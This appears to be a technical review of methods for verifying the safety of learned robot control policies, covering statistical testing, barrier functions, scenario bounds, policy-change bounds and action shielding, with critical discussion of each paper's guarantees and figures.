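Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) present Curr-ES in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*. The method trains a policy by making random changes to its network and moving towards those that work best, then tests the policy from random starting states. If the policy violates a safety limit or performs too poorly, Curr-ES adds the failed cases to the training set and resumes training. If the policy passes, Curr-ES enlarges the region of starting states and repeats the process.

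A pass means 99% confidence that the policy fails in at most 1% of episodes. Under the zero-failure formula, this requires 459 episodes without a failure. Repeated attempts at the test lower the confidence for the whole process unless the program applies a Bonferroni correction.

The initial region comes from a mathematical analysis of a simplified model. Curr-ES enlarged it 6.14 times for a pole balanced on a cart and 224 times for a quadrotor. Curcio and colleagues measured these violation rates in simulation:

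| Method | Cart-pole, initial | Cart-pole, enlarged | Quadrotor, initial | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 13.7% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 18.7% |
| SAC-Lag | 2.6% | 7.1% | 47.6% | 54.1% |
| Curr-ES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SAC-Lag was safer than SAC on the cart-pole but far less safe on the quadrotor. All the SAC policies were trained with varied physical parameters, and none passed the 1% test. However, the comparison favours Curr-ES because its progress determined the enlarged regions. Curr-ES also used up to 1,000 processor cores for 1.5 to 32 hours, while the SAC methods trained for a million steps on one core.

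On real machines, Curcio and colleagues compared two versions of Curr-ES with a traditional linear controller, sometimes with a powerful fan blowing at the robot. Both versions kept the pole balanced and completed the quadrotor's course, but the linear controller failed on the quadrotor when the fan was on. The team didn't run the SAC policies on real machines, so the experiment doesn't show how off-policy baselines transfer. There were also few real runs. Even six runs without a failure under identical conditions would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 39%.

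Passing the 1% test in one simulator didn't guarantee success elsewhere. Curcio and colleagues also tried policies from the first stage of training, which had passed the test on the small initial region. One failed to stabilise the cart-pole, and both quadrotor policies failed in a second, more realistic simulator. The final policies, which had passed on much larger regions, did transfer. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer, but they tested only a few policies on two machines, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

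A simulator can also rank policies in the wrong order. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) tested 13 walking policies on a humanoid robot and compared their ranking with the one from simulation. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was below 0.25. The policies all came from late in training, when their simulated rewards were similar, so a weak match isn't surprising. For five policies on rough ground, the correlation was 1 for overall reward but −0.3 for stability.

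Khor and Weng's remedy is to rank policies by their worst average reward under any distribution of states, ρ, that is close enough to the simulator's distribution, q:

$$\sum_s\frac{\rho(s)^2}{q(s)}-1\le k$$

The same idea can turn a simulated failure rate, p, into a limit on the real one, p′. If the two distributions of episodes satisfy this condition, then

$$p'\le p+\sqrt{k\,p(1-p)}$$

With k = 2.5, a 1% failure rate in simulation could mean a rate as high as 16.7% on the robot. This value gave the best match with the real ranking in Khor and Weng's first experiment, a correlation of 0.55, but they could identify it only after testing the real robot. The condition also excludes any state that never occurs in the simulator, such as a fall caused by a loose cable that nobody modelled.

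## Proving a bound on the probability of failure

Test episodes can bound a policy's failure rate only under the tested conditions, and the bound never reaches zero. A proof can rule out failure completely, cover an unlimited number of steps or apply to a policy that has never run. But it requires assumptions, usually about how the robot moves. If those assumptions are false, the true failure rate can be far above the proven bound.

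### Barrier functions

A *barrier function*, B, assigns each state a number that is never negative. The number is at least 1 in every unsafe state and at most η in every starting state. While the policy controls the robot, B must also not rise on average from one step to the next:

$$\mathbb{E}[B(s_{t+1})\mid s_t]\le B(s_t)$$

If all these conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most η. We can prove this by freezing each episode when it first becomes unsafe. The average of B over all episodes starts at η or lower and can't rise. B is at least 1 in every frozen episode, so at most a fraction η of episodes can be frozen. The argument works for any number of steps. This result is called Ville's inequality, and it extends Markov's inequality from a single moment to a whole episode.

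Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with positions 0 to 10. It stops for good at a charging dock at position 0 and falls off a ledge at position 10. Each step takes it one position towards the dock with probability 0.6 and one towards the ledge with probability 0.4. It starts at position 2. Three different barrier functions satisfy the conditions:

| B(x) | Bound on the probability of falling |
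|---|---|
| x/10 | 20% |
| 1.5^(x − 10) | 3.9% |
| (1.5^x − 1)/(1.5^10 − 1) | 2.2% |

The true probability is 2.2%, so all three bounds are correct, but the one from x/10 is very loose. If the floor is more slippery than the designer believed, and the robot moves either way with equal probability, the true probability of falling is 20%. Both exponential functions then rise on average, so their bounds no longer hold, but x/10 still satisfies the conditions and its bound of 20% is exact. A looser barrier function can therefore tolerate a larger error in the model.

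If an episode lasts at most T steps, the designer can let B rise by up to c per step on average, and the bound on the probability of failure becomes η + cT. With η = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the bound is 11% for an episode of 1,000 steps.

Finding a good barrier function is the hard part. If the dynamics are known, a solver can search for one among polynomials. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) do this for systems among moving obstacles in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*. They let B change over time, which gives tighter bounds because a position may be dangerous at one moment and safe at another.

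Often the designer knows how a machine responds to its motors but not how likely each gust of wind is. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) derives barrier guarantees for this case over an unlimited number of steps. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means the guarantee comes with a confidence level. According to *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026), earlier sampling methods for random systems also needed known constants, such as a limit on how sharply the dynamics and B can change.

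### A barrier for a learned model

When the dynamics are unknown, a network can learn them from data. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) trains one network to predict the next state and its randomness, and another to act as the barrier function for the predicted motion. The policy learns to earn reward while keeping η low. The paper calls the barrier "soft" because it describes the learned model, which may differ from the real system.

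Wang and colleagues' theorem guarantees a safety probability of at least 1 − η for the learned model. They then offer two ways to extend this guarantee to the real system, one much stronger than the other.

Under the *asymptotic bound*, the real system's safety probability is also at least 1 − η as the number of recorded trajectories goes to infinity. The proof assumes that the barrier function meets its conditions everywhere, that the data eventually cover the state space evenly, and that the real dynamics belong to a finite set of candidate models. The proof gives no bound for any finite amount of data.

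The *practical bound* does use finite data. Wang and colleagues run the model and the real system with the same policy and record the largest distance between the two states. They enlarge the unsafe region by that distance, retrain the barrier function and find its highest value on sampled model trajectories. They report 1 minus this value as the safety probability.

No theorem supports the practical bound. An unsampled trajectory could deviate further from the model than the sampled ones. Training also enforces the barrier conditions only on average over samples, so a high value in one unsafe state can offset a low value in another. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their barrier functions sometimes rise along a trajectory. The bound also has no confidence level.

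They tested each policy in 500 simulations and averaged over five training runs:

| System | Soft barrier, safe episodes | Practical bound | PPO-Lag, safe episodes | FOCOPS, safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system | 99.9% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Cart-pole | 100% | 86.6% | 89.3% | 84.2% |
| Rocket landing | 100% | 89.9% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Drone | 100% | 93.2% | 100% | 91% |

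Counting failures in simulation gives a better bound on safety than the barrier function does. For a policy with no failures in 500 simulations, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on safety is 99.4% at 95% confidence, compared with 86.6% from the practical method on the cart-pole. The barrier function is more useful during training, where it steers the policy away from unsafe states. The resulting policies were at least as safe as both baselines on every system, although neither baseline is off-policy.

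The method also can't handle HalfCheetah or the other walking robots in these benchmarks, because its model assumes smooth motion and a foot hitting the ground changes the motion abruptly.

### The scenario approach

The *scenario approach* needs no model of the dynamics. It fits a solution, such as a barrier function, to N randomly sampled episodes and then bounds the probability that a new episode will violate it. Suppose the solution has m adjustable parameters and k of the sampled episodes violate it. If the fitting problem is convex, the violation probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ when

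$$\binom{k+m-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+m-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\delta$$

For m = 1, this is the Clopper–Pearson bound. Each extra parameter makes the bound looser, because a more flexible solution can fit the sampled episodes by chance. With 1,000 clean episodes and 99.9% confidence, ε is 0.69% for one parameter and about 2.25% for ten.

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses this theorem to decide where a policy needs more training. The method compresses images of the robot into a short list of numbers and fits two linear barrier functions to them, a strict one that encloses states that look reliably safe and a lenient one that encloses a larger region. Training then continues from starting states that lead into the gap between the two.

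The two barrier functions provide a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a violation. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, the extra training narrowed the range from 11–41% to 9–18% on Ant, and from 21–48% to 10–15% on the cart-pole. Continuing with ordinary PPO instead gave 20–45% on Ant and 21–43% on the cart-pole. The ranges apply only if the robot faces the same distribution of episodes in use as in testing.

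These ranges aren't fully proven, because Prashant and Easwaran calculate them with a simplified formula that can be too optimistic. For k = 0 and m = 1, it gives ε = 0 for any N, so a single clean episode would rule out failure. The original theorem gives ε = 0.69% even after 1,000 clean episodes. The ranges are better treated as estimates, and their upper ends of 15% and 18% would be too high for most safety claims anyway.

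### Extending a bound to a new policy

A scenario bound applies to the policy that produced the episodes, so every change to the policy normally requires a new test. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, extend the bound from a tested *base policy* to a new policy before the new one has run at all. The condition is that the new policy never makes any action more than α times as likely as the base policy does:

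$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\le\alpha\,\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

If the base policy fails with probability at most ε, the new one fails within T steps with probability at most

$$\varepsilon\,\alpha^T$$

The probability of an episode is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probabilities of its actions and their outcomes. Changing the policy changes only the T action probabilities and multiplies each by at most α, so no episode can become more than α^T times as likely. Adding up the probabilities of all episodes that end in failure shows that failure, too, can become at most α^T times as likely.

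The bound grows quickly with T. For ε = 0.001 and α = 1.01, it is 0.0027 after 100 steps, but about 21 after 1,000 steps, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. For the bound to guarantee a failure probability below 1% over 1,000 steps, α can be at most 1.0023.

The theorem also allows for changes in the starting distribution and the dynamics, as long as there are similar limits on how much more likely any starting state or transition becomes. This rarely helps when moving from a simulator to a real robot. In a deterministic simulator, a small change in friction leads to a next state that previously had probability zero, so no finite α is large enough.

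SPoRt enforces the limit by adjusting the new policy's action distribution at every step. Both policies draw their motor commands from normal distributions, and the new distribution must be narrower than the base policy's. For a single motor command with α = 1.12, the mean can shift by at most about 11% of the base policy's standard deviation. A deterministic policy such as TD3's can't serve as the base, because any change would make some action infinitely more likely. Cloete and colleagues trained their base policy with SAC.

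They tested SPoRt on a Safety-Gymnasium task in which the Point robot has to reach a goal in time without entering a hazard. To keep the maximum episode length T small, they made the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual. The trained base policy then needed only about 14 steps on average, so they cut T from 100 steps to 21. About 10,000 test episodes put a bound of 0.9% on the base policy's probability of failure. The theoretical bound for the new policy reaches 10% at α = 1.12 and 100% at about α = 1.25.

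Actual failures hardly increased over this range. Upper bounds from 1,000 new test episodes stayed near 2.5%. Most of the difference from 0.9% comes from the smaller test, since the bound was similar at α = 1, where the two policies are identical. Above roughly α = 1.05, the 1,000-episode test gives a tighter bound than the theorem. The theorem is therefore most useful when even the first run of a new policy has to be safe. SPoRt uses it this way during training, running only policies that satisfy the limit.

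The theoretical bound is loose because it assumes that every action leading to failure becomes α times as likely at every step. Probabilities must add up to 1, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely, and the training does not favour the dangerous ones. A version of the policy trained under SPoRt's limit still had a bound of about 2.5% at α = 100. Another version, trained without regard to the hazard and restricted only afterwards, drove through it at the same α.

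The guarantee allowed only a small improvement. At α = 1.12, the robot reached its goal in 13.7 steps on average instead of 14.0, while the proven failure bound rose from 0.9% to 10%.

Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022) take a more practical approach in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*. They first test a safe controller while adding random changes of limited size to its commands. A learned policy may then make any change within the same limits. The first test doesn't guarantee that the learned policy is safe, because random changes partly cancel out, while a policy can push in the same direction at every step. In their experiment, the policy learned to choose changes near the edge of the permitted range. They therefore test the learned policy separately. Each test ran for 50 episodes without a failure, enough to show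 a safety probability of at least 95% with 92.3% confidence.

### Safety by construction

PS2, the method of Yun and colleagues, guarantees safety by correcting each action before the robot carries it out. It relies on a *backup policy* that can return the robot to a small region around a stable state, such as level flight. Inside that region, a simple linear controller provably keeps the robot safe forever.

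At every step, the program uses the known dynamics to predict where the backup policy would take the robot. A state is *recoverable* if the predicted path stays safe and reaches the small region within a fixed time. The program then finds the permitted action closest to the one the task policy proposes:

$$u^\star=\arg\min_{u\in K(x)}\lVert u-\pi(x)\rVert^2$$

K(x) is the set of actions that keep the robot recoverable from state x. It always contains the backup policy's action, so the program always has at least one action available. A network learns the backup policy from a reward that is higher the sooner the robot safely reaches the small region. The network doesn't need its own safety proof, because the program checks the backup policy's predicted path every time.

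The theorem states that a robot that starts in a recoverable state remains safe at every later step, whatever the task policy proposes. The guarantee is absolute rather than probabilistic, but it depends on strong assumptions. The dynamics must be deterministic and known, and the program must enforce the constraints exactly. In practice, the program checks the predicted path at a finite number of points, so safety between those points also requires smooth enough dynamics and frequent enough control.

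Yun and colleagues trained every method with ten seeds and ran 1,000 new episodes per seed, or 10,000 in total. In the lane-keeping task, the robot had to follow a path that swung 2.5 metres to each side while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre. The quadrotor had to follow a loop that rose above its ceiling. Perfect tracking was therefore unsafe on both tasks. Errors in the table are interquartile means over seeds, while the safety figures include every episode:

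| Method | Lane error (m) | Lane safety | Quadrotor error (m) | Quadrotor safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 0.52 | 30.0% | 1.94 | 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 | 64.2% | 10.62 | 70.0% |
| SAC, large fixed penalty | 1.11 | 100% | 1.14 | 99.9% |
| PS2, hand-designed backup | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 | 100% |
| PS2, learned backup | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 | 100% |

With the learned backup, PS2 tracked the lane about as well as SAC-Lag and never broke the constraint. The learned backup greatly improved tracking because a policy with more recoverable states has more freedom. Near the quadrotor's ceiling, the learned backup could recover from 69.3% of the tested states, compared with 35.5% for the hand-designed one.

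Ten policies without a failure can't alone rule out that up to 26% of new seeds would fail. The theorem also covers task policies from untested seeds, as long as the backup policy stays the same. A new backup policy has a different set of recoverable states, so someone would have to check that the robot still starts inside that set. The 10,000 episodes are still useful for checking the software and its approximations.

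The correction step, not the task network, provides the safety. When Yun and colleagues removed the correction after training on the quadrotor, safety fell to 0%. Adding it only after training gave 100% safety, but 41% to 45% worse tracking than training with it from the start.

SAC-Lag has a poor safety record in this comparison partly because it learns from experience alone, whereas PS2 has exact equations for the robot's motion. The comparison shows how valuable those equations can be, but not that PS2 would be safer than SAC-Lag on a robot whose dynamics are uncertain. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work.

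### A theorem for tables, an experiment with networks

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) combines reward and safety in a single prediction. The method first estimates how close the policy will come to failure. It then uses this *safety value* as a ceiling on predicted reward, so a dangerous action gets a low score however much reward it would bring. During training, an opponent disturbs the robot to try to make it fail.

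Rao and colleagues' proof applies to problems with finitely many states, actions and disturbances, where a table can hold a separate score for every combination. Let Ω be the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, whatever the opponent does. A table is safe if actions that are certain to keep the state in Ω have scores of at least 0, and every other action has a clearly negative score against some disturbance. They prove that a safe table stays safe during learning. A policy that follows such a table and starts in Ω never leaves Ω, whatever the sequence of disturbances.

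The theorem concerns an idealised, continuous version of the learning process. It assumes that the safety values clearly identify every action that could lead out of Ω, and that the designer scales the safety margin by a large enough factor. It applies only if learning begins with a safe table or one very close to it.

For robots, Rao and colleagues replace the table with neural networks in JointSAC, a method built on SAC. The proof no longer applies, because a network uses the same weights for many states, so an update for one state can also change the scores of others, which doesn't happen in a table. Suppose the network for HalfCheetah correctly gives a score of −0.2 to a speed of 3.22 metres per second, which is over the limit of 3.2096. An update that raises the score at 3.20 by 0.5 could raise the score at 3.22 by nearly as much, to about 0.3, and the policy would then treat the unsafe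 speed as safe.

The proof also assumes an opponent that chooses the worst disturbance in every state, whereas JointSAC trains a network to find harmful disturbances, and that network may miss some. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neural approximation breaks the strict guarantee.

That leaves the experimental evidence, which is good. They trained JointSAC on 11 tasks with five seeds and ran 300 test episodes per policy, or 1,500 per task, with the opponent active. The highest average cost on any task was 0.03, and seven tasks had an average of 0.00. SAC-Lag had a higher average cost than JointSAC on nine tasks and a lower return on eight.

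The average cost of 0.03 on the one-legged Hopper may hide a much less safe policy. Its standard deviation across the five seeds is 0.08. A spread that large means that one policy accounts for almost all of the cost, averaging about 0.17 per episode. If each violation adds 1 to the cost, that policy could have failed in as many as 17% of its episodes.

Where the results table lists a cost of 0.00, rounding could hide a few violations. If there were none, the 95% upper bound on any one policy's failure rate would be about 1%, and the bound on the probability that a new seed fails would be 45%, as it is whenever five policies are tested and none fails. The theorem for finite tables can't reduce either number.

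### How to state a certificate

"Certified 90% safe" could describe very different guarantees. A complete certificate specifies the event it bounds, the horizon (how long the bound lasts), the starting states, the confidence level and the assumptions. Two of the guarantees above would read as follows:

| | SPoRt at α = 1.12 | PS2 on the quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Entering the hazard or not reaching the goal in time | Rising above 3 metres |
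| Bound | At most 10% | Never |
| Horizon | One episode of 21 steps | Unlimited |
| Starting states | Drawn at random as in the base policy's test | Any recoverable state |
| Confidence | 99.99999% | Not statistical |
| Assumptions | Same dynamics and starting distribution as in the test, α never exceeded | Known deterministic dynamics, exact constraints, fast enough control |

The confidence level in the SPoRt column refers only to the test of the base policy and doesn't cover the possibility that an assumption is false.

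SPoRt's 10% bound is an average over starting states, so it would allow a policy that always fails from one tenth of them and never fails from the others. A barrier function's bound would rule that policy out because it applies to each starting state separately.

A bound for one episode can also be misleading for a robot that runs all day. With a failure probability of 0.9% per episode, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent episodes is about 60%. A barrier function that never rises on average bounds the probability of failure over the whole future, but only as long as the robot isn't reset to a new starting state.

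Some assumptions can be checked while the robot is working. If a barrier function keeps rising on average along the robot's actual path, the dynamics no longer match the certificate. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) presents a monitor that collects statistical evidence of this mismatch without knowing the dynamics. An alarm would justify stopping the robot or switching to a backup controller, since the original bound may no longer hold.
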